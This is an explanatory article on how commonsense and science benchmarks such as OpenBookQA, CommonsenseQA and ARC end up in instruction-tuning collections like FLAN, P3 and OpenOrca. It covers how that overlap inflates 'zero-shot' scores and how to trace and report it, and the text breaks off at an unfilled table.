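# Commonsense and science question benchmarks in instruction-tuning data: how overlap arises, inflates zero-shot scores, and is detected and reported

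## The benchmarks, instruction tuning and the meaning of "zero-shot"

Commonsense and science question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, nearly always multiple choice. Researchers use them to score and compare language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A benchmark usually has a training split for teaching a model, a validation split for tuning it, and a test split for the final score. The separation matters because a model trained on a question may answer it from memory, which makes its score a poor measure of how well it answers new questions.

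Developers also use the training splits for instruction tuning, which is further training of a language model on tasks written as instructions with answers. Existing question sets are a ready supply of such tasks. The mixture is the collection of datasets used in this training, with a sampling weight for each. A model can therefore be trained on thousands of a benchmark's training questions and later receive a "zero-shot" score on the same benchmark, a label that many readers take to mean that the model was never trained on the task. Overlap is any content that the training data and the benchmark share. Its harm depends on which part of the benchmark was used in training, how the evaluator computes the score, and what the developer claims the score shows.

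### The question sets

OpenBookQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, imitates an open-book exam in which the "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, describe how paid online workers wrote the questions. A worker combined one fact from the list with a piece of common knowledge to write a question with one right answer and three wrong ones. The worker then had to confirm that two simple programs, one built on text search and one on word association, both got the question wrong. Five other workers tried to answer it, and the question was kept if at least four succeeded. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 failed that check. An expert then filtered the validation and test splits again.

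OpenBookQA includes the question "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", which is based on the fact that metal conducts heat. The options are a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy at a store and a Calvin Klein cotton hat. Guessing yields 25%, and Mihaylov and colleagues put human accuracy close to 92%. They also trained some deliberately simple models, including one that never saw the question text and one that looked for the odd option out, and these reached up to 48%. The workers who wrote the answers had left patterns in the wording. A model trained on OpenBookQA's training questions can learn those patterns along with any science.

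*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) starts from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Workers saw a source concept such as "river" and three targets that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Each worker wrote three questions, each with a different target as its only right answer, then added two more wrong options per question, one from ConceptNet and one invented. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge", and the wrong options are "waterfall", "valley", "stream" and "bottom". Random guessing among five options would average 20%, while people scored 88.9%.

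CommonsenseQA is officially split at random, so questions about the same source concept can appear in both the training and scoring sets. Talmor and colleagues compared this split with one that kept source concepts apart. After training, BERT-large, a Google language model that was strong at the time, scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the other. The researchers suspect that networks memorised the link between a concept and one answer, and were misled when the concept reappeared with a different answer. Whatever the explanation, CommonsenseQA's training questions closely resemble the ones used for scoring, and often share some of their answer options.

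*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of 7,787 science questions from school exams for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. Clark and colleagues ran a text-search program and a word-association program on every question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the rest became the Easy set. One Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with luster, mass, weight and hardness as options. The answer is luster, but the word-association program was misled because "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness". Nearly all ARC questions have four options, and a few have three or five, so random guessing would score about 25%. Because the questions were exam material before they became a dataset, copies may appear on web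 pages unrelated to ARC.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Training | Validation | Test | Split usually scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | 4,957 | 500 | 500 | test |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 9,741 | 1,221 | 1,140 | validation |
| ARC-Easy | 3 to 5 | about 25% | 2,251 | 570 | 2,376 | test |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 to 5 | about 25% | 1,119 | 299 | 1,172 | test |

The CommonsenseQA figures are for the current release and come from the *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. They add up to 12,102 questions; the 2018 paper counted 12,247. An early version, which Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* lists as discontinued, had three options per question, so very old scores are not comparable with new ones.

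Five other sets often appear beside these three:

- SciQ consists of crowdsourced science exam questions.
- QASC, short for "question answering via sentence composition", has science questions that require the solver to combine facts.
- PIQA gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it.
- Social IQa describes a small social situation and asks, with three options, about the people in it, for instance how they would feel.
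- HellaSwag gives the beginning of a passage and four possible continuations.

All of these benchmarks are old by the standards of the field, and strong models score near the maximum on some of them. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for scoring language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) report that the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.4% on OpenBookQA, 95.5% on ARC-Challenge and 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Developers of smaller models still report scores on them. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, uses ARC-Challenge both in English and in an Italian machine translation.

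The last column of the table depends on whether a benchmark's test answers are public. Gu and colleagues score a model on the test split if they are and on the validation split if they are not. They therefore use the test splits of OpenBookQA and ARC, and the validation splits of CommonsenseQA, PIQA, Social IQa and HellaSwag. According to Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA* site, researchers should email their predictions to two of the dataset's creators, who evaluate test results at most once every two weeks. Few developers will wait for that, so papers normally report CommonsenseQA scores on the 1,221 validation questions.

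A developer assembling an instruction-tuning mixture may consider validation data acceptable to include, since its official purpose is tuning. But for CommonsenseQA, whose test answers are withheld, almost everyone reports scores on the validation split instead. Including that split in the mixture therefore compromises the reported scores as much as including a leaked test set would.

A benchmark's size also affects how easily inflation can be detected. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. For a model that scores 77% on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so inflation of two or three points is hard to detect from a single score.

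### Instruction tuning and templates

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The Google team wanted a model that could carry out a task from a plain description. Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have taken too many resources, so they converted 62 existing datasets. The overlap problem stems from this reuse, because researchers already used those datasets to test models.

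The conversion works through templates. A template is a fixed wording that turns a dataset record into an instruction and an answer. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, define it as a pair of functions, one producing the input text and one producing the target text. Hugging Face distributes OpenBookQA with fields for the question, the options, the key of the right answer and the science fact behind it. The heat question looks roughly like this as a record:

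```
question_stem:  Which of these would let the most heat travel through?
choices:        a new pair of jeans | a steel spoon in a cafeteria |
                a cotton candy at a store | a calvin klein cotton hat
answerKey:      B
fact1:          metal is a thermal conductor
```

An illustrative template, in the style of Wei and colleagues, could be:

```
input:   Answer this science question. {question_stem}
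         OPTIONS: {choices, one per line}
target:  {the choice that answerKey points to}
```

Filled in, the template yields this training example:

```
input:   Answer this science question. Which of these would let
         the most heat travel through?
         OPTIONS:
         - a new pair of jeans
         - a steel spoon in a cafeteria
         - a cotton candy at a store
         - a calvin klein cotton hat
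target:  a steel spoon in a cafeteria
```

Training then adjusts the model to make the target more probable given the input. The template in this example omits the science fact, but another might include it and make the question easier.

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset and picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one as positive or negative. Sanh and colleagues invited outside researchers to contribute templates and collected 2,073 for 177 datasets. The same question can therefore reach a model in a dozen wordings, some of which no longer look like a question. Wei and colleagues also capped each dataset at 30,000 examples so that large datasets would not dominate small ones. OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC all have training splits well below that cap,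 so a mixture under the same rule could include them in full.

### Cloze and option-listed scoring

Evaluators use two main methods to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, followed by the word "Answer:". The evaluator puts each option in turn after that word, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. This method fits the heat question somewhat awkwardly, because the model has to score "a steel spoon in a cafeteria" as an answer to "which of these" when the prompt doesn't list the options.

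Raw probabilities also favour short and common phrases, and few texts contain the phrase "a steel spoon in a cafeteria" whatever the question. Evaluators correct for this in several ways. Some divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the option. For OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues recommend comparing the option's probability after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:":

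$$\text{score}(a_i) = \ln \frac{P(a_i \mid \text{question})}{P(a_i \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

An option then scores well if the question makes it more likely than it would otherwise be.

In option-listed scoring, the prompt contains the question and all four options, labelled A to D, and the evaluator checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct letter. A person would take the exam in the same format, but it requires the model to match answers to letters, which weaker models often fail to do.

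The choice of scoring method can change a score more than most kinds of overlap could. Gu and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions with five solved examples in the prompt. It scored 37.0% with raw cloze scoring, 56.2% with the correction above, and 77.2% with the options listed. OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead did better with cloze scoring (55.8%) than with the options listed (27.0%, barely above chance).

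Gu and colleagues therefore run both methods and keep the better result for each model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo series, follows the same rule. The rule is fair to models of different strength, but it complicates comparisons before and after instruction tuning. If a model scores best with cloze before tuning and with listed options afterwards, part of the difference comes from a new ability to handle lettered options, so measuring what the tuning added requires both scores. Evaluators sometimes mix the methods by listing the options but ranking the answer texts instead of the letters, and Gu and colleagues note that the results usually fall between those of the two methods.

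### What "zero-shot" can mean

In its narrow sense, "zero-shot" describes only the prompt used at test time, which contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A five-shot prompt has five solved examples before the question.

In the other sense, a score is zero-shot if the model never trained on the task. Wei and colleagues use this sense when they report results on "unseen" tasks, as do Sanh and colleagues when they evaluate on held-out tasks, meaning tasks they deliberately left out of the training mixture. The two papers differ on what counts as the same task, so a score can be zero-shot under one paper's definition but not the other's.

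A result can be zero-shot in either sense without being zero-shot in the other. If a developer tunes a model on CommonsenseQA's 9,741 training questions and then tests it with prompts that contain no solved examples, the result is zero-shot only in the prompt sense. If an evaluator takes a model that has never trained on CommonsenseQA and puts five solved training questions into the prompt, as Gu and colleagues do, the score is five-shot even though the model has had no training on the task. Many papers use the prompt sense when they label a table column "0-shot" but the training-history sense when they discuss generalisation in the surrounding text.

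Sanh and colleagues report the median score over all templates for a dataset. They do not pick the template that scores best on validation data, because that choice would let information from the benchmark influence the result, even if the model had never trained on the benchmark. Wei and colleagues report the average over templates, but they also give the test score of the template that did best on validation questions.

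### Kinds of overlap, and when overlap is contamination

Training-split exposure means that the model trained on a benchmark's training questions but not on the questions used to score it. For example, a model might train on OpenBookQA's 4,957 training questions and then be scored on its 500 test questions. From the training questions, it may have learned some science, the question writers' style and patterns in the wrong answers they wrote.

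Test-question leakage means that the model trained on the test questions, with or without their answers. It can happen by accident, for example when a general web crawl picks up an old school exam that contains ARC test questions. Sanh and colleagues also point out that many websites consist only of trivia questions and answers. For CommonsenseQA, the validation questions count as test questions here, because the published scores come from them.

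Format exposure is the mildest kind. The model is trained on other questions of the same form, such as SciQ questions with lettered options, and then tested on ARC. It has already learned to compare the options and reply with a letter. For a model like OLMo-7B, that skill alone could add many points when the options are listed and almost none under cloze scoring.

Overlap becomes contamination when it makes a reported score mean something other than what the developer claims. For example, a model trained on CommonsenseQA's training split might score 80% on the benchmark. If the developer discloses that training, the score is an ordinary supervised result, which is the use the benchmark's creators intended for the split. If the developer presents the score as evidence that the model can handle a task it was never taught, the score is contaminated. Leaked test questions invalidate both claims,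 because both depend on the questions being new to the model. Format exposure seldom invalidates a claim, unless the claim is that tuning gave the model more knowledge.

Two results from Gu and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell the kinds apart from scores alone. Between OLMo-7B and its successor OLMo-7B-0424, the cloze score on CommonsenseQA barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.4%. With listed options, the score rose from 20.8%, which is chance, to 85.8%. Llama 3 70B, a model ten times the size, scored 83.2%, though it beat OLMo-7B-0424 by almost 27 points on ARC-Challenge. Learning the lettered format would explain the rise from chance, but probably not the higher score than the much larger model on this one benchmark. That looks more like the effect of having CommonsenseQA's own questions in the training data. Gu and colleagues do not investigate the cause, which would require examining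 what the model trained on.

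## Tracing how a benchmark gets into a training mixture

Developers rarely publish a model's training history in one place. They name a few large collections, each collection has its own list of datasets, and some of those datasets are older ones under a new name. CommonsenseQA's training questions, for instance, are in the mixture of a well-known instruction-tuned model whose dataset list does not contain the name "CommonsenseQA". To find them, a reader has to follow the lists down to the original questions:

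1. List every dataset the developer declares, for every phase of training. This includes pre-training, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns from general text.
2. Open each collection's own task list, which is usually in a paper's appendix or in the code. Note the exact version, because two versions of a collection can differ by the very benchmark in question.
3. Look up where each unfamiliar dataset came from. Dataset pages on Hugging Face often have a "source datasets" field, and a dataset's loading script contains the addresses of the files it downloads.
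4. Note which split the developer trained on, and separately which split they used to choose between versions of the model.
5. If another model wrote any of the data, find out where its prompts came from. Then trace that model's training data in the same way.

The trace sometimes ends at an unpublished list. The benchmark's status is then unknown, and a reader should not record it as absent.

### Direct inclusion

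The simplest route is for a developer to put the benchmark's training split into the mixture. *UnifiedQA* (2020), by Khashabi, Min and colleagues, is an early example. They trained a single question-answering system on four question formats, and report that it also did well on datasets it had not trained on. Because the paper discusses both training and test datasets, a reader who finds a benchmark named in it still needs to check which role the benchmark had.

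FLAN raises a similar difficulty because it is several models. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, for each cluster they wanted to test, trained a separate model on the others. OpenBookQA is in the reading comprehension cluster, ARC is in the cluster for questions answered without a source text, and PIQA and HellaSwag are in the commonsense cluster. CommonsenseQA is not among the commonsense datasets they report on. The model they scored on OpenBookQA had not trained on it, but the one they scored on translation had. Anyone who reuses the whole 2021 mixture gets OpenBookQA, ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag.

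FLAN's sampling weights also favour small benchmarks. Wei and colleagues capped each dataset at 30,000 examples and gave no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. OpenBookQA, with 4,957 training questions, is therefore sampled as often as a dataset of 30,000. If the mixture includes all 62 datasets, at least one training example in 62 comes from OpenBookQA.

The next big mixture came with T0, the model introduced in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Its training data come from Sanh and colleagues' collection of templates, P3 (the Public Pool of Prompts). They released three main versions of the model, and a suffix decides which benchmarks it trained on:

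- T0 trained on SciQ, QASC and Social IQa, but not on OpenBookQA, ARC, PIQA or HellaSwag.
- T0+ adds the datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate its model GPT-3, and these include OpenBookQA, both parts of ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag.
- T0++ adds most of SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, and keeps everything in T0+.

The T0 paper labels OpenBookQA inconsistently. Its appendix of templates marks the dataset "Used in evaluation", but its table of datasets lists it in the training mixtures of T0+ and T0++ and leaves the evaluation column empty for it. The table is more reliable because it matches the paper's description of T0+.

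That table does not list any version of CommonsenseQA, but it does list "cos_e/v1.11", with a tick for all three models. CoS-E stands for Common Sense Explanations, a dataset in which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) added written explanations to CommonsenseQA questions. Its "source datasets" field on Hugging Face contains "extended|commonsense_qa", and its loading script downloads CommonsenseQA's own files and joins them to the explanations by question ID. Version 1.11 has 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions, the same numbers as CommonsenseQA. The script also downloads the test questions but puts them in neither split.

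An older version, 1.0, has 7,610 training and 950 validation questions with three options each, and corresponds to the discontinued early version of CommonsenseQA. Someone comparing question counts could easily miss the connection with the wrong version of either dataset.

T0 therefore trained on CommonsenseQA's questions in many wordings. P3 has eleven templates for CoS-E. In six of them, the model has to pick the answer, three by repeating its text and three by giving its letter. In the other five, the prompt includes the right answer and the model has to explain it. One of these five turns a question from version 1.0 on Hugging Face, about where a lantern is likely to be "if a lantern is not for sale", into a request to explain why "house" agrees with common sense. The eleven templates turn the 9,741 training questions into about 107,000 training examples.

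The split matters a great deal for CoS-E because published CommonsenseQA scores are computed on its validation questions. Sanh and colleagues trained their models on the training splits, but they chose the final version of each model by its score on the validation splits of the same datasets. CommonsenseQA's validation questions therefore slightly influenced which version of T0 they released, so T0's score on those questions is not entirely independent of them. This influence is much weaker than that of training on the questions, since CoS-E was only one of several dozen datasets used in the selection.

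Later collections have far longer task lists. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, compare the main ones with their own collection, Flan 2022, and estimate how many tasks each shares with it:

| Collection | Models trained on it | Tasks | Tasks also in Flan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | UnifiedQA | 46 | 46 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Tk-Instruct | 1,613 | 1,556 |
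| xP3 | BLOOMZ, mT0 | 71 | 53 |
| OPT-IML | OPT-IML | 2,207 | about 2,067 |

These counts depend on how each collection defines a task. The Natural Instructions line, which includes Super-NaturalInstructions, divides datasets especially finely. Its first release had 61 tasks made from nine datasets, including writing questions and writing wrong answers as well as answering questions. A benchmark in such a collection may appear under several task names, and a reader has to look for all of them.

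xP3 extends P3 to many languages, so a search for a benchmark's English text could miss some of what is there. OPT-IML presents a different problem. Longpre and colleagues note that its sources are public but that its developers did not release the assembled collection, with its templates and processing. They put the share of P3 in OPT-IML's sampling weights at 45%, which makes CoS-E the obvious entry to look for. A large overlap between two collections does not settle whether one particular benchmark is in both, however. For that, each collection's own list is the only good evidence.

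### Collections of collections

Flan 2022 combines most of these lists. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a combination of FLAN 2021, all the datasets in P3, Super-NaturalInstructions, and extra data for reasoning, dialogue and writing programs. By their count, it has 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. Google used it to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, and many other developers have since built on it. About 46% of the sampling weight goes to FLAN 2021 together with the new dialogue and program data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions.

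The merger undoes earlier researchers' exclusions. Sanh and colleagues kept OpenBookQA and ARC out of the basic T0 mixture, but Flan 2022 includes all of P3, and FLAN 2021 also contributes both benchmarks. CommonsenseQA was not among FLAN 2021's reported commonsense datasets, but it enters through P3 as CoS-E. Anyone who trains on all of Flan 2022 therefore trains on questions from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC, as well as PIQA, HellaSwag, SciQ, QASC and Social IQa.

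Longpre and colleagues use ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge as held-in tests, meaning that both datasets are in the training mixture, so their presence doesn't have to be inferred. They score the models on the validation splits, which implies that they trained on the training splits and kept the validation questions out of training.

CommonsenseQA seems to have a second way into the mixture, through the chain-of-thought data, where the target is a written explanation that leads to the answer. Longpre and colleagues test reasoning on five datasets with such explanations, including CommonsenseQA, and list them separately from the held-in and held-out tests. For details of the reasoning data, they refer to Chung and colleagues (2022), *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, so a full trace has to continue there. The result would affect the estimate of how much exposure occurred more than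 whether it occurred, since CoS-E already brings in the questions.

Flan 2022's held-in datasets also include a set of middle-school science exams from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made ARC. ARC's questions come from school exams for some of the same ages, so the two sets could share questions. A search for identical wording would show whether they do.

Other groups have built collections on top of these. *The OIG Dataset*, from LAION, a community that produces open training data, combines 30 datasets and 43 million dialogue-style instructions. LAION attributes about 75% of it to academic datasets such as P3, Natural Instructions and FLAN. If a developer declares only "OIG", a reader has to open at least two more lists to find any benchmark's name, because OIG itself contains other collections.

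### The auxiliary training set of MMLU

MMLU is an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, from the sciences to law. Longpre and colleagues held it out of Flan 2022 and used it as a test. MMLU itself has almost no training questions, so its creators distribute it with an auxiliary training set of multiple-choice questions from other sources.

The set is generally understood to include questions from ARC, OpenBookQA, and two reading comprehension datasets, RACE and MCTest. CommonsenseQA is not usually named among its sources. Anyone relying on this for a particular model should check the files for the full list of sources and the splits the questions came from.

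This route is easy to overlook because the name refers to a different benchmark. If a developer reports training on "MMLU (train)" or "auxiliary_train", readers will treat the model's MMLU score with caution. Its ARC and OpenBookQA scores may need even more caution, since the model was trained on questions from those benchmarks that are of the same kind, and by the same writers, as the test questions.

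### Questions answered again by a stronger model

From 2023, many developers of small models stopped using the original answers in these collections. They sent the prompts to a stronger model and trained on its longer, better-explained responses. This form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, changes the answers but usually leaves the questions unchanged.

Microsoft's Orca models made the method popular. *Orca 2* describes a new dataset of about 817,000 training examples, with prompts drawn mainly from the Flan 2022 collection. Microsoft trained the model in stages on data that included Flan's original answers, the first Orca's data, and the new dataset. The same benchmark question could therefore have appeared with the official answer at one stage and with a stronger model's explanation at another.

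Microsoft did not immediately release the data for the first Orca, and other developers rebuilt it. In *Dolphin*, Hartford lists about one million Flan prompts with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 3.5 million with answers from its GPT-3.5. Hartford mostly followed Orca's proportions but included all 75,000 chain-of-thought prompts, whereas Orca had used a sample.

OpenOrca is another reconstruction. To have enough prompts to draw from, its developers first generated the entire Flan collection, which they published as *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, a dataset of nearly 300 gigabytes. The files fall into five groups: Flan 2021, T0, Super-NaturalInstructions, chain-of-thought and dialogue. Within a group, the same data may come in up to four forms, with or without solved examples and with or without a list of options. The dataset page doesn't list the benchmarks, so anyone checking for OpenBookQA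 has to go back to the papers or search the files.

OpenOrca's own rows keep only a little more. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, each row has an ID, a system prompt (a general instruction to the model), a question and a response. The ID begins with "niv", "t0", "cot" or "flan", depending on which part of Flan the question came from. For example, an arithmetic problem in a dataset of this kind on Hugging Face has the ID "cot.86217". The rows no longer include the original dataset's name or the split.

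Some distilled datasets are better documented. One on Hugging Face labels every row with its task, and the labels include "cos_e", "piqa" and both parts of ARC. Templates can also make a question look very different from its usual form. One PIQA item in this dataset presents a single method for sealing a leaking dryer vent and asks whether it makes sense, yes or no, instead of offering two solutions.

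At the other extreme, one conversational dataset on Hugging Face has no such labels on its rows. One row asks what people planning a surprise party started to do when a car pulled up. It gives five short options, and the reply explains the choice of "hide from". The row looks very much like a CommonsenseQA question, but only a comparison with the benchmark's files could confirm that.

Because distillers usually take a sample of the prompts, a reader might suppose that most benchmark questions drop out along the way. The many templates work against this. If a developer keeps a random share *f* of all prompts, and a question appears in *k* different wordings, the probability that at least one of them survives is

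$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

Suppose a developer keeps a random 5% of the prompts, and each of CommonsenseQA's 9,741 training questions appears in eleven wordings, as in P3. Each question then has about a 43% chance of keeping at least one wording, so roughly 4,200 questions would remain in the sample. Real samples are not perfectly random, and developers often draw different shares from different parts of Flan, but taking a small sample clearly doesn't decontaminate the data.

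Prompts with solved examples spread the questions further. Longpre and colleagues built these prompts by putting two, three or five solved examples before the question. If a distiller uses such a prompt, the stronger model writes a new answer only to the last question, and the solved examples keep their official answers.

Developers also ask stronger models to write new questions, not just answer existing ones, and the origins of these questions are much harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues report that about 20 of the 117 tasks in Unnatural Instructions, an early collection of this type, are also in Flan 2022. They list the overlap as "Unknown" for Self-Instruct, which researchers generated with GPT-3. A model that has memorised a benchmark question might reproduce it, or write a close variant, when asked for a new science question. Nobody outside the company can list the benchmarks a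 closed model trained on, so outsiders cannot complete the last step of the procedure.

### Instruction data in pre-training

Some developers add instruction data to the pre-training text, often in a final phase that uses more of what they consider their best material. Longpre and colleagues mark two collections in their comparison as combined with pre-training: ExMix, a 2021 collection of 107 tasks, and the 77 tasks behind GLM-130B, a large Chinese and English model from 2022. They estimate that 65 of those 77 tasks are also in Flan 2022.

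This is the hardest route to notice, because developers present the result as a base model, one with no instruction tuning. Evaluators often use base models as the "before" measurement. If the base model was already trained on OpenBookQA's questions, the comparison will understate the effect of later training on them.

The Flan collection may also explain why CommonsenseQA scores, measured with the answer options listed in the prompt, jumped from OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424. The newer model's corpus, Dolma 1.7, is understood to contain a copy of Flan, which the older corpus lacked. If that copy is complete, OLMo-7B-0424 trained on CommonsenseQA's questions through Flan's CoS-E data before any instruction tuning. OLMo 2 appears to use Flan data again in its last phase of pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for these models, so anyone can test this explanation by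 searching the data for CommonsenseQA's questions.

Alibaba's Qwen models are harder to trace. Their developers have described mixing instruction data into pre-training, but only in general terms that don't identify specific benchmarks. For Qwen, and for any model released in 2026, readers can't know whether the training data included OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA or ARC without a dataset list that covers every phase of training.

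### Which benchmark is in which collection

In the table below, "not listed" means that the dataset is missing from the published results. A question mark means that a reader would have to check the collection's own task list or files to settle the entry.

| Collection | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | PIQA, HellaSwag | SciQ, QASC, Social IQa | Split used for training | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
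| FLAN 2021 | yes | not listed | yes | yes | not listed | training | results tables of Wei and colleagues |
| T0 | no | yes, as CoS-E | no | no | yes | training | dataset table of Sanh and colleagues |
| T0+, T0++ | yes | yes, as CoS-E | yes | yes | yes | training | dataset table of Sanh and colleagues |
| Flan 2022 | yes | yes, as CoS-E | yes | yes | yes | training for ARC, ? for the rest | Longpre and colleagues, with the FLAN 2021 and P3 lists |
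| UnifiedQA, Super-NaturalInstructions, OPT-IML, xP3 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | each collection's task list |
| MMLU auxiliary set | probably | ? | probably | ? | ? | ? | the distributed files |
| Orca 2, OpenOrca, Dolphin | likely, in part | likely, in part | likely, in part | likely, in part | likely, in part | ? | a search of the data, where public |
| OLMo-7B-0424 pre-training | probably | probably | probably | probably | probably | ? | a search of Dolma 1.7 |
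| Qwen pre-training | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The entries for Orca 2, OpenOrca and Dolphin are marked "likely" because their developers sampled from a collection that contains all of these benchmarks. Only a very selective sample would leave out an entire benchmark. It is much less certain that the sample includes any given question.

### One question from CommonsenseQA to a chat model

One of the questions in CoS-E is "What could water turn into?", with the options ocean, humidifier, ice cube, drip and skating rink. The path from the benchmark to a finished model would look like this:

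| Stage | Form of the question | Name attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | question, five options and the key of the right answer | CommonsenseQA |
| CoS-E 1.11 | the same, with a written explanation | cos_e |
| P3 | question, an instruction to choose the most suitable option, and options lettered A to E, with "C" as the target | cos_e |
| Flan 2022 | the P3 prompt, sometimes after other solved examples | T0 |
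| OpenOrca | the Flan prompt and a new answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | "t0" and a number |
| Model trained on OpenOrca | no longer a separate item | OpenOrca |

The early stages are well documented. The question is in a row labeled "cos_e" in the distilled dataset on Hugging Face, worded exactly as in one of P3's lettered templates. The target, originally just "C", is now a short explanation that water can turn into ice cubes at 0 degrees Celsius or below, followed by the letter. The label does not include the split, but CoS-E has about eight training questions for every validation question, so this one most likely comes from CommonsenseQA's training split. If it came from the validation split, training on this row would be test-question leakage.

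OpenOrca should contain questions from CoS-E, under IDs that begin with "t0". This is an inference, based on Flan 2022 including P3's datasets and OpenOrca drawing on Flan 2022. Such an ID would not identify CommonsenseQA as the source of a question.

The final stage could be OpenOrca-Preview1-13B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B that Lian, Goodson and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOrca_Preview1*, trained on part of OpenOrca. On the model card, they cite their immediate sources, the Orca paper and the Flan Collection. To judge the model's CommonsenseQA score, a reader would have to go from Flan to P3, from P3 to CoS-E, and from CoS-E's loading script to the benchmark. Lian and colleagues report that they used only 6% of the data, so a reader would also have to search the text of that sample to find out whether the model trained on the water question.

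## Deciding whether a score may be called zero-shot

Once a reader has traced a model's training data, they still have to decide whether its score on a benchmark counts as zero-shot. In the prompt sense this is easy, because the prompt either contains solved examples or does not. In the training-history sense, researchers disagree about how far the training data must be from the benchmark. They use three rules of increasing strictness:

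| Rule | The model must not have trained on | Training that breaks the rule for OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen question | the questions used for scoring | its 500 test questions |
| Unseen dataset | any part of the benchmark | its 4,957 training questions |
| Unseen task type | any dataset of the same type | SciQ or QASC, if all multiple-choice question sets count as one type |

A score that meets only the unseen-question rule is an ordinary supervised result. A score that meets the unseen-dataset rule shows that the model can handle questions from writers whose habits it has not learned. The unseen-task-type rule is closest to what many readers mean by "zero-shot", but it only works if researchers can agree on the task types.

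### FLAN's separate models

Wei and colleagues applied the task-type rule to FLAN. They count a dataset as unseen only if the model trained on nothing from any of that dataset's clusters, so they trained several models. They also left out of training any cluster too similar to the one being tested. For example, they left out the cluster for reading comprehension with commonsense when testing either reading comprehension or commonsense. They also left out paraphrase detection when testing natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and vice versa.

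OpenBookQA and ARC are in different clusters, so their scores come from two different models. Neither model had trained on the benchmark in question:

| Benchmark | Untuned model | GPT-3 | FLAN | T5-11B, trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 41.8% | 57.6% | 77.4% | 85.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.4% | below FLAN | 79.5% | 92.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.0% | below FLAN | 61.7% | 81.1% |

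The untuned model is LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter model that Google tuned to make FLAN. FLAN's scores are averages over several templates, with no solved examples in the prompt. Adding solved examples hardly changed its OpenBookQA score, which was 77.2% with them.

FLAN's scores are zero-shot in both senses under Wei and colleagues' rule. Its gain over the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, is harder to interpret because FLAN's prompts listed the answer options, whereas LaMDA-PT received GPT-3's prompts, which suit cloze scoring. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B gained 21 points when Gu and colleagues switched from corrected cloze scoring to listed options. Some of FLAN's 36-point gain on the same benchmark may therefore come from listing the options rather than from instruction tuning.

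The clusters also separate OpenBookQA from ARC, although both consist of school-level science questions. Wei and colleagues therefore scored each dataset with a model that had trained on the other. They acknowledge that assigning datasets to clusters is partly subjective, and another team could reasonably have put these two together.

An experiment in "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that practice on similar questions does not fully explain FLAN's success. A second model was tuned on the same datasets without instructions, using only inputs and outputs. It averaged 58.2 on three reading comprehension sets, including OpenBookQA, while FLAN averaged 77.4. Both models had trained on ARC, so ARC's questions cannot account for the difference. However, the second model still received instructions at test time, and some of its errors may have come from not recognising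 the task.

Wei and colleagues also looked for test questions in the pre-training data. They flagged every question that shared a run of roughly 13 words with that data, and compared the score on the unflagged questions with the overall score. Since the overall score includes the unflagged questions, this comparison makes any difference look smaller than it is. Their counts also allow a direct comparison of flagged and unflagged questions:

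| Benchmark | Share flagged | Score on unflagged questions | Score on flagged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
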